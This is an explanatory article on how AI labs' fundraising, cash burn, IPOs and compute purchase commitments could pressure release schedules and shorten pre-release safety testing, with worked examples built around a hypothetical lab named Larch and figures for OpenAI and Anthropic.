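# Fundraising, cash burn and investor conditions as pressure on AI release schedules

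## How does a lab's need for money bear on when it releases a model?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. The companies that develop them are usually called labs. Training such a model and running it for customers takes an enormous amount of computing capacity, or "compute", and a lab has to pay for much of it before the model earns anything. Google can pay for this from its other businesses. OpenAI and Anthropic have no older business to draw on, so they have repeatedly raised money from investors.

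Releasing a model brings in paying customers, so the lab starts to recover the money it spent. It also gives investors something to judge when the lab next asks them for funds. But safety testing before release takes time, and the worry is that a lab short of money will release sooner than it otherwise would and test less. Checking whether that happens requires some knowledge of how labs release models and some terms from company finance.

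### From finished training to launch

A trained model goes through roughly four stages before the public can use it, though the details differ between labs and much of the work overlaps.

Before releasing a model, a lab runs safety evaluations and tries to break the model's safeguards, which together are called pre-release testing. Some of this testing is automated and uses large sets of tasks to check, for example, whether the model could help someone break into a computer network or make a dangerous pathogen. Specialists called red-teamers also spend days or weeks trying to get the model to do things it should refuse, and the lab may invite outside groups to try as well.

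The lab then fixes problems by training the model further or adding a filter that blocks certain requests and answers. Ideally it tests the model again, since a fix in one place can cause a fault in another. After that, the lab may give limited access to a few chosen customers or researchers, who use the model for real work and report what goes wrong. Launch, or general release, is when anyone who signs up can use it.

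Some of these stages are much easier to shorten than others. Automatic tests take as long as the computers need, and more computers make them faster. Red-teaming has no natural end, so the lab decides how many weeks it lasts. It is easy to shorten because a shorter search produces a shorter list of faults, with no visible sign of what was missed. A lab can also fix the worst faults first and leave the rest until after launch, add a filter when retraining would take longer, or repeat only some of the tests after a fix. It can skip limited access altogether. The launch itself offers little time to save, though the lab can publish the documents describing the test results after it releases the model.

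A lab can release a model sooner without testing it less. It can hire more testers, run stages in parallel, or stop training earlier. It can also start testing on partly trained versions of the model, though those results may not hold for the final one. So outsiders can't tell from an early launch date alone whether the lab cut testing, and they rarely know what date it had originally planned.

### The money terms, worked through one small company

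Suppose a lab called Larch provides $100 million worth of service to customers in one year. That is its revenue for the year. Business grew during the year, and revenue in December was $12 million. Run-rate revenue is the revenue of a recent short period scaled up to a year, so Larch's run-rate revenue based on December is twelve times $12 million, or $144 million. Larch has not earned that much in any year, but it will over the next year if every month is as good as December.

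Labs like to quote run-rate revenue because growth makes it flattering. Standard accounting rules do not define it. *Anthropic's S-1*, an analysis by Augment, a marketplace for private-company shares, says companies usually base it on recent revenue but sometimes on recent bookings. It can differ widely from actual revenue. Anthropic's revenue for July to September 2026 was $16,956 million, according to figures Rijo (2026) took from the company's filings in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Four such quarters would make about $68 billion, roughly twice Anthropic's actual revenue from January to September.

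Larch's staff, compute and other running costs come to $260 million. Subtracting these from revenue gives an operating loss of $160 million. The net loss also includes interest, tax, and gains or losses on financial contracts. Larch pays $5 million of interest on a bank loan and books a $135 million loss on some notes it once sold to investors (explained below), so its net loss is $300 million.

Neither loss shows how much money left the bank. For that Larch has to start again from the operating loss of $160 million and make some corrections:

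- Staff took $20 million of their pay in shares, which cost no cash. That leaves $140 million.
- The bank did collect its $5 million of interest, so the figure goes up to $145 million.
- Some customers paid $15 million in advance for next year's service, which brings it down to $130 million.
- In late December Larch bought $50 million of servers. The accounts will spread that cost over several years, but the cash has gone, and the total is $180 million.

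This last number is the cash burn, the cash a company spends in a period minus the cash it takes in, not counting money raised from investors and lenders. It works out to $15 million a month. If Larch has $270 million in the bank, its runway, the time its cash will last at that rate, is 18 months.

Larch holds a funding round to lengthen its runway, selling new shares to private investors at an agreed valuation. The valuation is the price of one share times the number of shares. Larch has 80 million shares and sells 20 million more at $9 each, raising $180 million. Its valuation is $720 million before the new money and $900 million with it. The press uses both figures, so a valuation in a headline could be either one. When Anthropic raised $65 billion in 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion, as Fortune (2026) reported, that valuation included the $65 billion.

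With another $180 million in the bank, Larch could last 30 months. But investors do not always pay all at once. Suppose they pay in three instalments, or tranches, of $60 million each, and owe the last one only if Larch's revenue doubles within a year. That requirement is a funding condition, something that must happen before an investor has to pay, or to pay in full. On the day of signing, Larch has $330 million and 22 months of runway, and the investors have promised the other $120 million but not yet paid it.

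A runway estimate also holds only if burn stays the same, and it often doesn't. Larch now signs a purchase commitment, a contract to buy computing capacity over several years. It must pay $240 million over four years whether or not it uses the machines, which raises its burn by $5 million a month. Even with all three tranches paid, its runway falls from 30 months to 22.5.

### Selling shares to the public

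A company can also raise money through an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares on a stock exchange. Before selling the shares, it must publish a prospectus, a long disclosure document. In the United States, the company files this as part of Form S-1 with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market. The SEC does not vouch for the contents, and the company must state this on the cover of the prospectus.

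Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had submitted a confidential draft registration statement, which gave it the option to go public once the SEC finished its review. The first public version, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), followed on 26 October and left the price and number of shares blank. By 17 November, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) had added these figures, listing 825 million shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each. About 24 million of those shares belonged to existing holders, who would receive the money from their sale instead of the company.

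The next day Anthropic set the price at $83, above its own range, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). Trading began on 19 November. The sale raised a record $81.3 billion and the shares opened at $111.50, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. The jump brought Anthropic no cash, because by then investors were trading the shares among themselves.

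OpenAI announced in June 2026 that it too had filed a confidential draft for an IPO, but that it had not decided when to go public and thought some of its plans would be easier to carry out as a private company. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* put its valuation at the time at $852 billion.

### Why a net loss can mislead

Larch's convertible notes help explain a strange number in Anthropic's accounts. A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. Larch once borrowed $45 million through notes that convert into a fixed number of shares. Its share price quadrupled over the year, so the notes are now worth $180 million, and Larch records the $135 million increase as a loss. Larch has not paid out any cash, and when the lenders convert, it will give them shares. The loss falls on the other shareholders, who will own a smaller part of a company that has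 become far more valuable.

The same thing happened to Anthropic in the first half of 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports that the company had a net loss of $80.7 billion on that revenue, one of the largest half-year losses any company has recorded. The rising value of convertible notes accounted for $72.4 billion of the loss, while the operating loss was only $693 million. Anthropic's operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, subtracted the $482 million spent on equipment and found about $3.45 billion left over, so the company burned no cash in those six months.

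Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, went further and argued that the holders had in effect already converted the notes, so the "loss" was just the stock going up. That seems right as a statement about cash. The net loss grew because investors valued Anthropic more highly, which is when a company can raise money most easily, so the larger loss suggests the opposite of what a loss usually does.

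Some large losses, though, are more than bookkeeping. Dina (2026), in *'We must pay Google the difference'*, relayed a Reuters report on the draft prospectus that put Anthropic's net loss for 2025 at $42 billion, about $34 billion of it from the same kind of charge. The company also had an operating loss of $8.06 billion on revenue of nearly $4.6 billion, and most of that was an ordinary loss from costs exceeding sales.

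Operating losses also need careful interpretation. Rijo reported that Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, but that its costs included a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for a donation-matching program. Without that charge, it would have had an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) puts the quarter's net loss at $23.3 billion, again mostly from the notes.

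Cash burn, runway and the bills a lab has already agreed to pay matter for release dates, rather than net income, because a lab can run out of cash.

### Two pressures and a contest

Suppose Larch has a new model ready for testing and feels it must launch soon. It might feel this way for two quite different reasons.

Financing pressure gives a lab a reason to release sooner even if no rival could overtake it. If Larch had no rivals, its 18 months of runway would still run out, and its investors would still owe the last tranche only if revenue doubled. Releasing a new model may be the surest way to double it.

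Rivalry pressure is a reason to release sooner that would remain even if the lab had all the cash it needed. If Larch had unlimited money but still faced competitors, it might still hurry, because customers and good researchers drift towards whichever lab has the best model, or because its leaders want to set the standard for everybody else.

Competition and the need for money can also combine to make a lab hurry. Suppose an investor has $180 million to place and will choose between Larch and a competitor after seeing what each has released by the spring. This is a funding contest, in which labs compete for the same investors' money. Larch's reason to hurry would disappear if it had no rivals or if it didn't need cash, so neither pressure is enough to produce it alone.

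AI labs already compete for investors' money. SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's AI business, raised $75 billion from the stock market in June 2026, the same month that OpenAI and Anthropic announced their draft IPO filings. Fortune presented Anthropic's filing as a chance to get ahead of its longtime rival in going public. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* grouped the three companies' offerings together and warned that public investors would demand more predictable economics. This race to sell shares does not prove that any lab released a model early. The two pressures are usually both present in a real decision, which makes them harder to separate than their definitions suggest.

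### Three claims

"Money pressure makes AI less safe" packs three claims into one, and each needs its own evidence.

One is that labs need money. Accounts, contracts and prospectuses can settle that, lab by lab and year by year.

Another possibility is that a lab's need for money moves its release dates. A launch shortly before a funding round is weak evidence of this. If Larch releases a model every four months, some launch will fall within the four months before any round it holds, whatever its reasons for choosing the date. A document or witness showing that the lab picked the date with its finances in mind would be better evidence. The need for money could also delay a release, since a lab about to sell shares has good reason to avoid an embarrassing launch.

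The last claim is that moving release dates reduces safety. To check this, one has to know what work the lab dropped to meet the earlier date, and whether that work would have caught anything worth fixing. Larch could bring a launch forward by a month to please an investor without reducing safety, if it hired enough extra testers to do the same work in less time. It could also keep its date and save money by hiring fewer testers, which would make the model less safe without changing the release date.

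## How much cash do the labs burn, and how soon must they raise more?

OpenAI still relies on investors to cover its running costs, while Anthropic currently does not. OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in 2026. Anthropic took in more cash than it spent in the first half of the year, then raised almost $118 billion by selling shares in November.

Anthropic's figures are generally more trustworthy than OpenAI's. Most of them come from documents it filed with the SEC, and investors can sue a company over false statements in a prospectus. OpenAI is still private, so most of its figures come from leaks, and its figures for 2027 onwards are forecasts.

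### OpenAI's losses and forecasts

The most reliable figures for OpenAI come from its audited 2025 accounts, which leaked in June 2026. Zitron published the main figures in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. The Financial Times (FT) independently verified them, according to Tolomia's (2026) *OpenAI's leaked financials reveal soaring losses as it prepares to go public*.

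OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion in 2025, up from $3.7 billion the year before. Its costs were $34 billion, which left an operating loss of $20.92 billion. (The net loss in the headlines was $38.5 billion, but that figure includes a large bookkeeping charge from OpenAI's conversion from a nonprofit, much like the charge on Anthropic's notes.)

OpenAI spent $19.18 billion on research and development, more than its revenue. Its "cost of revenue", which for a lab is largely the cost of running models for customers, was $7.5 billion. So OpenAI took in more from its customers than it spent on serving them, and most of the loss came from developing new models.

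Some of the money also circulates between OpenAI and its shareholders. Cape Fear Advisors' *OpenAI, adding it up* reports that half of OpenAI's costs, $17.2 billion, went to Microsoft, a large shareholder and OpenAI's main supplier. About 9% of OpenAI's revenue came from Microsoft and SoftBank, another large shareholder.

There are no audited figures for 2026 yet. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) cites people familiar with the company's finances, who said that spending had accelerated sharply in the second half of the year. They also said OpenAI would burn about 80% more cash in 2026 than it had forecast and expected to burn another $40 billion in 2027.

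*OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026) cites FT reporting that OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion and an operating loss of about $13.5 billion in the third quarter. At that rate, it would lose $54 billion over a year. This is more than the $45 billion in cash it expects to burn this year, partly because the operating loss includes staff pay in shares, which uses no cash, and partly because OpenAI spent less in the first half.

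OpenAI's expected burn for 2027 has fallen. Cape Fear Advisors gave earlier projections of $25 to $27 billion for 2026 and $57 to $63 billion for 2027, or $82 to $90 billion over the two years. The new figures add up to $85 billion. If both sets measure the same thing, OpenAI has moved some spending from 2027 to 2026, and the two-year total has hardly changed.

But the 2027 figure depends on revenue tripling, from about $35 billion to about $105 billion. If revenue only doubled, to $70 billion, and costs stayed as planned, OpenAI would burn $75 billion instead of $40 billion. The actual burn would be somewhat lower, since fewer customers cost less to serve, but still very large.

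OpenAI has predicted its revenue better than its spending. In November 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that the company expected to spend roughly $22 billion that year on sales of $13 billion. Sales did reach $13 billion, beating an earlier internal target of $10 billion, according to *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). Audited costs were $12 billion higher than expected. Some of that gap may be share-based pay and other non-cash items that the forecast left out, but cash burn for 2026 has also been higher than expected.

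In a July 2026 investor presentation, OpenAI projected that it would burn a total of $278 billion from 2026 to 2030 (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). That was lower than its previous projection, even though its planned spending on compute had risen.

### The autumn 2026 funding round

Until then, OpenAI had paid for its losses mainly by selling shares. In March 2026 it closed a $122 billion round at a valuation of $852 billion, the largest private fundraising on record. *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company had no debt in June and was spending only $46 million a quarter on equipment and buildings. Other companies build the data centers, and OpenAI pays to use them.

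In September it went back to investors for $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. The timing was bad because that same month OpenAI told investors that its run-rate revenue would be $50 billion, nearly $20 billion less than it had told them a month earlier (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble*, citing FT and Reuters reporting).

The $50 billion figure fits the quarter's actual revenue much better than the $70 billion one. A run rate of $70 billion means $5.8 billion in a single month, well over half of what OpenAI earned in the whole quarter. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) calls the $50 billion "net" revenue, so the higher figure may have included money that OpenAI passes on to others. Investors were annoyed either way, and Landymore writes that they found the company's finances opaque and worried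 about how fast it was burning cash.

OpenAI gave investors until Friday, 30 October to commit to its funding round, and some reduced the amounts they had planned to invest. OpenAI cut its target to at most $20 billion and the valuation to $1.25 trillion. Investors from the United Arab Emirates and the investment firm Coatue were leading the round, according to *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026), and OpenAI also planned to approach wealthy families and individuals.

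Deutscher reports that $11 billion arrived on 6 November. The other $9 billion has been harder to raise, and by early December OpenAI had given investors more time. *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026) cites a financial adviser who told the FT that not one wealthy client had shown interest, and that existing investors had needed "lots of arm twisting". AI shares were falling generally, and Anthropic had just offered the same investors another option.

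OpenAI's other ways of raising money have also become slower or more expensive. In June, SiliconANGLE (2026) expected the company to go public by the end of the year and reported that it hoped to raise at least $60 billion. Faisal now puts the IPO in the first half of 2027. Two investors told the FT that unless the mood improves quickly, OpenAI might have to go public at a valuation below $1.25 trillion.

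OpenAI plans to borrow, but no major agency has given it a credit rating, a judgement of how likely a borrower is to repay. Lenders usually charge unrated borrowers more.

OpenAI could probably have raised more money by asking for less per share. Even the reduced valuation of $1.25 trillion was nearly 50% above the $852 billion of March, eight months earlier, and some of the investors who declined may simply have thought the shares too expensive. Raising $20 billion means selling 1.6% of the company at the reduced valuation, or about 2.3% at the March one. Selling the larger stake would hardly be ruinous, although the lower price would displease existing shareholders and set an awkward precedent for the IPO.

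### How long would $20 billion last?

At a burn of $45 billion a year, or $3.75 billion a month, the full $20 billion round would last 5.3 months. The $11 billion received so far covers just under three months, and the outstanding $9 billion would cover about two and a half. Spending sped up during 2026, so the current monthly burn is probably above the year's average, and the money would run out sooner. At the $40 billion burn forecast for 2027, the full round would last six months.

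The 5.3 months is only the time that the new round adds to OpenAI's runway. The total runway also depends on how much cash OpenAI already has. The last audited figure was roughly $25 billion, at the end of 2025.

Adding the $122 billion from March and the $11 billion from November to that $25 billion, then subtracting the $45 billion burned during 2026, gives a rough estimate of $113 billion for OpenAI's cash at the end of the year. That would last almost three years at the 2027 burn rate.

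That is the optimistic end of the range. EconoTimes' *Financial Times Reports OpenAI Seeks $20 Billion at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) describes the $122 billion as investor commitments, which can take years to turn into cash, especially when backers such as SoftBank and Amazon have attached terms. If only half of it had arrived by the end of 2026, OpenAI would have $52 billion left, or less than 16 months of runway.

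| | All of the March money paid | Half of it paid |
|---|---|---|
| Cash at the end of 2025 | $25 billion | $25 billion |
| From the March round | $122 billion | $61 billion |
| From the autumn round so far | $11 billion | $11 billion |
| Burned in 2026 | −$45 billion | −$45 billion |
| Left at the end of 2026 | $113 billion | $52 billion |
| Runway at $40 billion a year | 34 months | 16 months |

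The half-paid column is only an illustration, because OpenAI has not said how much of the March money it has received. In both cases, an IPO in the first half of 2027 would come before the cash ran out, so an emergency this winter is unlikely unless OpenAI has received much less than half of the March money.

OpenAI's need for money is much clearer over a longer period. Its cash at the end of 2025, all of the March money and a full $20 billion from the autumn round add up to $167 billion. The July presentation projected that it would burn $278 billion by 2030, which leaves a gap of $111 billion. The gap could be larger now, because the presentation came before the estimate for 2026 jumped to $45 billion. OpenAI will have to raise or borrow that money, or burn less than planned.

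A successful model can help with all of these. According to Deutscher, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in November that growth had been slow in the first half of 2026 and had picked up after the company launched GPT-5.6 Sol in June. He also partly credited OpenAI's coding tools and its ChatGPT Work application. This shows why a lab about to raise money would want a new model on the market, though nothing in Brockman's account suggests that OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol early.

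### Anthropic before and after its IPO

Fortune reported in November 2025 that Anthropic and OpenAI were still burning cash at similar rates relative to their revenue. Anthropic expected its burn to fall to about a third of revenue in 2026, while OpenAI expected its losses to keep growing for years.

Anthropic did far better than its own forecast. Its operations used $1.5 billion of cash in the first half of 2025 but generated cash a year later. *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026), citing the company's S-1, reports revenue of $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $11.6 billion in the second, when Anthropic made its first operating profit. It had an operating loss again in the third quarter, but only because of the large non-cash charge for donation matching.

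Anthropic had meanwhile been raising money very quickly. It raised $13 billion in September 2025 at a valuation of $183 billion, according to InterCapital, and $30 billion in February 2026 at $380 billion, according to Augment. In the $65 billion round in May, investors valued it at more than five times the September figure.

By the time it filed its S-1, Anthropic had raised about $141 billion in total and still had $131 billion on hand, by Mowshowitz's count. Others who read the same filing give lower figures. Tully reports $122 billion in cash and short-term investments, and Blake (2026), in *Anthropic IPO S-1 Shows $80.7B Loss on $16.3B Revenue*, reports $112.4 billion in cash. The highest figure probably also includes investments that take longer to sell. Even the lowest figure is more than twice what OpenAI expects to burn in 2026.

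Anthropic then went public. Reports of how much the IPO raised range from $81 billion to more than $100 billion, and both can be right. The lower figure covers only the main offering of 980 million shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). The banks running the sale also had an option to buy 147 million more shares at the same price, and they used all of it, which increased the public offering to $93.5 billion.

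Anthropic also sold $26 billion of non-voting shares privately to seven companies that supply chips or computing capacity: AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC. Anthropic (2026) gave the final numbers when both sales closed on 20 November.

| Part of the sale | Shares | Amount at $83 a share |
|---|---|---|
| Main offering | 980 million | $81.3 billion |
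| Extra shares bought by the banks | 147 million | $12.2 billion |
| Private sale to seven companies | 313 million | $26.0 billion |
| Total | 1,440 million | $119.5 billion |
| Less shares sold by existing holders | 24 million | −$2.0 billion |
| Anthropic's share, before fees | 1,417 million | $117.6 billion |

Adding $117.6 billion to Tully's $122 billion gives Anthropic about $240 billion, before subtracting fees and its spending since June. At OpenAI's rate of cash burn, that would last 5.3 years, compared with 5.3 months for OpenAI's whole autumn round if it fills.

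Anthropic could still need to raise more money from investors. It warned in its S-1 that it expected costs to rise and losses to continue, and it has signed compute contracts worth several times its cash. Its revenue growth also slowed in the third quarter. Williams thinks Anthropic can easily pay for those contracts if revenue keeps growing exponentially, but could struggle if demand for its products is close to its limit. That is a risk for the next few years, though. With $240 billion, Anthropic doesn't need to rush out a model this winter to pay its bills.

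### Labs with other sources of money

Google and Meta pay for their models out of large, profitable advertising businesses. Williams found that Google and Berkshire Hathaway were the only companies outside banking with more cash than Anthropic at the end of June. Google's and Meta's shareholders can complain about the cost of AI, and a fall in the share price may well make managers cut back, but neither company has to raise money from new investors before it can train its next model.

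SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, is less exposed to a single failed funding round than OpenAI is, because its parent, SpaceX, has a rocket and satellite business and the money from its June IPO. SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic, a rival of SpaceXAI, has also agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month through 2029, or $15 billion a year, to use its supercomputers. But SpaceXAI depends on SpaceX, which is spending heavily on equipment and has only just raised cash from the stock market.

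Funding varies just as much among Chinese labs. Alibaba and ByteDance can pay for AI from their shopping and advertising businesses, as Google and Meta do. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer, which paid for its early work. Zhipu and MiniMax sold shares on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026, and Moonshot has raised its money from private investors. Zhipu, MiniMax and Moonshot have no rich parent company, so they depend on outside investors as OpenAI does, though for much smaller sums. Being listed makes it easier for Zhipu and MiniMax to sell more shares, but only if investors want to buy them.

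Among the largest labs, only OpenAI depends on its next funding round to carry out its present plans. It could survive a failed round for quite a while by developing fewer new models, as long as its compute contracts let it cut back. Without research and development, its operating loss in 2025 would have been $1.7 billion instead of $20.9 billion. But a lab that cut its research that deeply would soon be selling outdated models.

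## What do compute purchase commitments force a lab to do?

A purchase commitment forces a lab to pay for computing capacity, usually for years, whether or not it has a new model to run. The commitment does not set a release deadline, but the lab has to find the money. By autumn 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had each promised their suppliers well over half a trillion dollars.

### How the contracts work

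Labs reserve compute years ahead because, if they rented it by the hour, they might find none available in the month they wanted to launch a model. The supplier is usually a cloud provider, which rents out the computers in its data centers and often has to build the data center first. In return, the lab guarantees a minimum payment, whereas with hourly rental it would pay only for what it used.

Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, lists the minimums that Anthropic owes its three main cloud providers:

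| Supplier | Minimum payment | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | $16.5 billion |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11.0 billion |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | $6.7 billion |

If Anthropic uses less than the minimum at Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference. It can leave the Amazon contract only if Amazon seriously breaches it and does not fix the breach. The Microsoft contract has a similar rule, but Anthropic can also cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered.

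A compute supplier generally earns its money only as it delivers working machines, so a late data center delays both the lab's compute and its bill. Microsoft told investors in October 2026 that some of the chips it rents from other companies were running late. Part of the capacity that OpenAI has reserved at Amazon will use Trainium 4, a chip that Amazon did not expect to ship until 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon invests $50 billion in OpenAI*.

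Some contracts are much easier to leave. Anthropic's May 2026 agreement to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 comes to nearly $45 billion, but Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reports that either side can end it with 90 days' notice. With that notice period, once payments reached the full rate, Anthropic was committed to only about $3.75 billion at any time, a twelfth of the total. SpaceX can take its machines back with the same notice. The two companies have since signed further deals, and *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) puts their total at up to $120.5 billion through 2029.

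A lab with spare machines may also be able to rent them out, if its contract allows that. SpaceX, which owns its data centers, uses its Colossus sites for its own Grok models and rents some of the capacity to Anthropic, according to its prospectus (quoted in Willison, 2026). A lab might recover most of its money this way when compute is scarce, but it would get very little back in a glut.

### OpenAI's shifting totals

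In autumn 2025 OpenAI was talking about $1.4 trillion of commitments. Ma (2025) recounts how Brad Gerstner, an investor and podcast host, asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, how a company with a reported $13 billion of revenue could promise that much. Altman replied that revenue was well above $13 billion. (The audited accounts later put it at $13.07 billion for the whole year.)

Three months later, the total had apparently fallen sharply. Ghaffary (2026), in *OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030*, reported that OpenAI was telling investors it planned to spend about $600 billion by 2030. In July, Hess (2026), in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*, reported a higher projection of $750 billion, and an OpenAI presentation from the same month gave a figure of $856 billion.

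These totals cover different periods and probably different things. The $1.4 trillion was for eight years, according to The Daily Upside, while the later projections stop at 2030. Stan points out that the $600 billion was for "compute" and the $856 billion for computing power and infrastructure, so some of the increase may come from a wider definition. Dividing each total by its number of years makes them easier to compare, assuming that the later ones all start in 2026:

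| When | Total | What it counts | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | $1.4 trillion | Infrastructure commitments over eight years | $175 billion |
| February 2026 | $600 billion | Planned compute spending to 2030 | $120 billion |
| July 2026 | $750 billion | Projected compute spending to 2030 | $150 billion |
| July 2026 presentation | $856 billion | Compute and infrastructure, 2026 to 2030 | $171 billion |

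So the February cut was about 31% per year instead of the 57% that the headlines implied, and by July the yearly figure was almost back to where it had started. OpenAI was also still signing contracts. By late April 2026 it had signed up 10 gigawatts of capacity in the United States, a target it had originally set for 2029, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026) reported. (A large nuclear power plant produces about one gigawatt.)

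A company cannot move binding debts up and down like this, so much of the $1.4 trillion must have been a plan. OpenAI's financial statements are a better guide to what it owes. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s suspiciously clean balance sheet is about to get a hard look* reports that OpenAI had about $665 billion of purchase commitments on 31 March 2026, mostly for compute. They do not appear as debt on its balance sheet because OpenAI has not yet received what it will be paying for. Parekh (2026), in *Anthropic's $517B vs OpenAI's $750B Compute Race*, describes the same $665 billion as an earlier forecast of spending to 2030, so the figure may be mislabeled in one of the two sources.

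The figure does fit OpenAI's main cloud contracts, though:

- **Microsoft:** OpenAI agreed in October 2025 to buy another $250 billion of cloud services. In exchange, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's compute, according to GeekWire.
- **Oracle:** The contract is worth $300 billion, at $60 billion a year from 2027.
- **Amazon:** OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract in November 2025 and added $100 billion over eight years in early 2026, when Amazon also agreed to buy OpenAI shares.

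These add up to $688 billion. The Oracle figures come from *OpenAI: The IPO That Cannot Afford to Wait* (Rolfes, 2026), a note for the data company PitchBook. Rolfes puts OpenAI's total obligations at $1.15 trillion, a figure from a list by the investor Tunguz. (Rolfes's amounts for each supplier add up to $1.25 trillion because they include the extra $100 billion for Amazon.) Deals with the chip companies Broadcom, Nvidia and AMD make up about $540 billion of the total. If the $665 billion is right, most of the chip deals were not yet firm orders in March.

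Suppliers may relax even their firm contracts with OpenAI if it gets into financial trouble. They had borrowed about $96 billion by November 2025 to build and equip data centers, according to a Financial Times analysis cited by Fortune (2025). A supplier that borrowed to serve OpenAI could sue for payment, but it might do better to let OpenAI pay later, since an OpenAI bankruptcy would leave it with the debt and empty buildings. A supplier with other customers waiting would have less reason to accept a delay.

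### Anthropic's commitments

Anthropic's total has only gone up. In late 2025 it told investors it would spend $180 billion renting servers through 2029, according to Parekh. By the time it filed its S-1 in October 2026, its commitments were roughly $800 billion by Mowshowitz's count, and he expected it to need more compute. Other readers of the filing got smaller totals, partly because they left out some of the leases. One of the largest leases, for data centers Anthropic is setting up with partners, will cost it $125.2 billion in rent.

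Anthropic's compute commitments total $900.9 billion, according to the latest figure, from an amendment on 10 November. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the 12 months after 30 September 2026 and expects $451.6 billion to come due before the end of 2030, with nearly all the rest due between 2031 and 2045. The full total may be higher. Sean notes that the previous version of the table, which came to $895.4 billion, left out $125 to $150 billion of Google chips for 2028 to 2031. Including them would bring the total to just over $1 trillion.

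Like OpenAI's totals, these numbers include both firm and soft commitments. The minimums owed to Google, Amazon and Microsoft make up only 31% of the $895.4 billion.

### Does a fixed bill make delay expensive?

Rolfes writes that OpenAI's obligations are fixed while its revenue is not, and calls the mismatch "existential" if growth does not accelerate. Anthropic has the same mismatch. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from business customers who pay for what they use, and that many customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June, Anthropic's customers had committed by contract to about $10.8 billion of future purchases, 15% of what the company must pay in the next year alone.

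The size of a lab's compute bill is a poor guide to what it would cost the lab to delay a finished model, so a large bill alone doesn't show that the lab can't afford to wait.

Suppose a lab owes $36.5 billion a year for compute, or $100 million a day, and its safety team asks for 30 more days to test a new model. The lab has to pay $3 billion for compute over those 30 days even if it launches the model tomorrow, so the $3 billion is not a cost of the delay.

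The lab does lose revenue by waiting. If the new model would bring in an extra $40 million a day, a 30-day delay costs $1.2 billion, or less if some customers buy a month later.

The contract does make the delay more expensive. If the lab rented its machines by the hour, it might spend $15 million a day on serving those extra customers, which it would save by waiting. The delay would then cost $25 million a day, or $750 million in total. Under a fixed contract, the lab pays for the machines either way, so it loses the full $1.2 billion. The commitment therefore adds $450 million to the cost of the delay, far less than $3 billion.

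Even the $450 million figure depends on the machines otherwise standing idle, and a lab can nearly always find a use for them, such as training its next model or running the extra tests. According to Kahn, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on compute and infrastructure for research and development in the first half of 2026, while serving customers cost it $2.4 billion.

Whether the lab can afford the delay depends on how much cash it has. Say its existing products earn $70 million a day, which leaves it $30 million short of its daily compute bill (ignoring its other costs). With $20 billion in the bank, it could cover that shortfall for 22 months. With $1 billion, it would run out in 33 days. That is long enough for the 30 days of testing, but if the testers found a fault that took another week to fix, the lab would miss a payment. Launching now would turn the daily shortfall into a $10 million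 surplus. The bill and the lost revenue are the same in both cases, but only the lab with $1 billion has a strong reason to hurry.

Anthropic is currently much more like the lab with $20 billion. Its compute bill for the next year averages $194 million a day, slightly more than its third-quarter revenue of $184 million a day. But it had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and its share sales in November nearly doubled that. The combined money would pay the year's compute bill more than three times over, even with no revenue.

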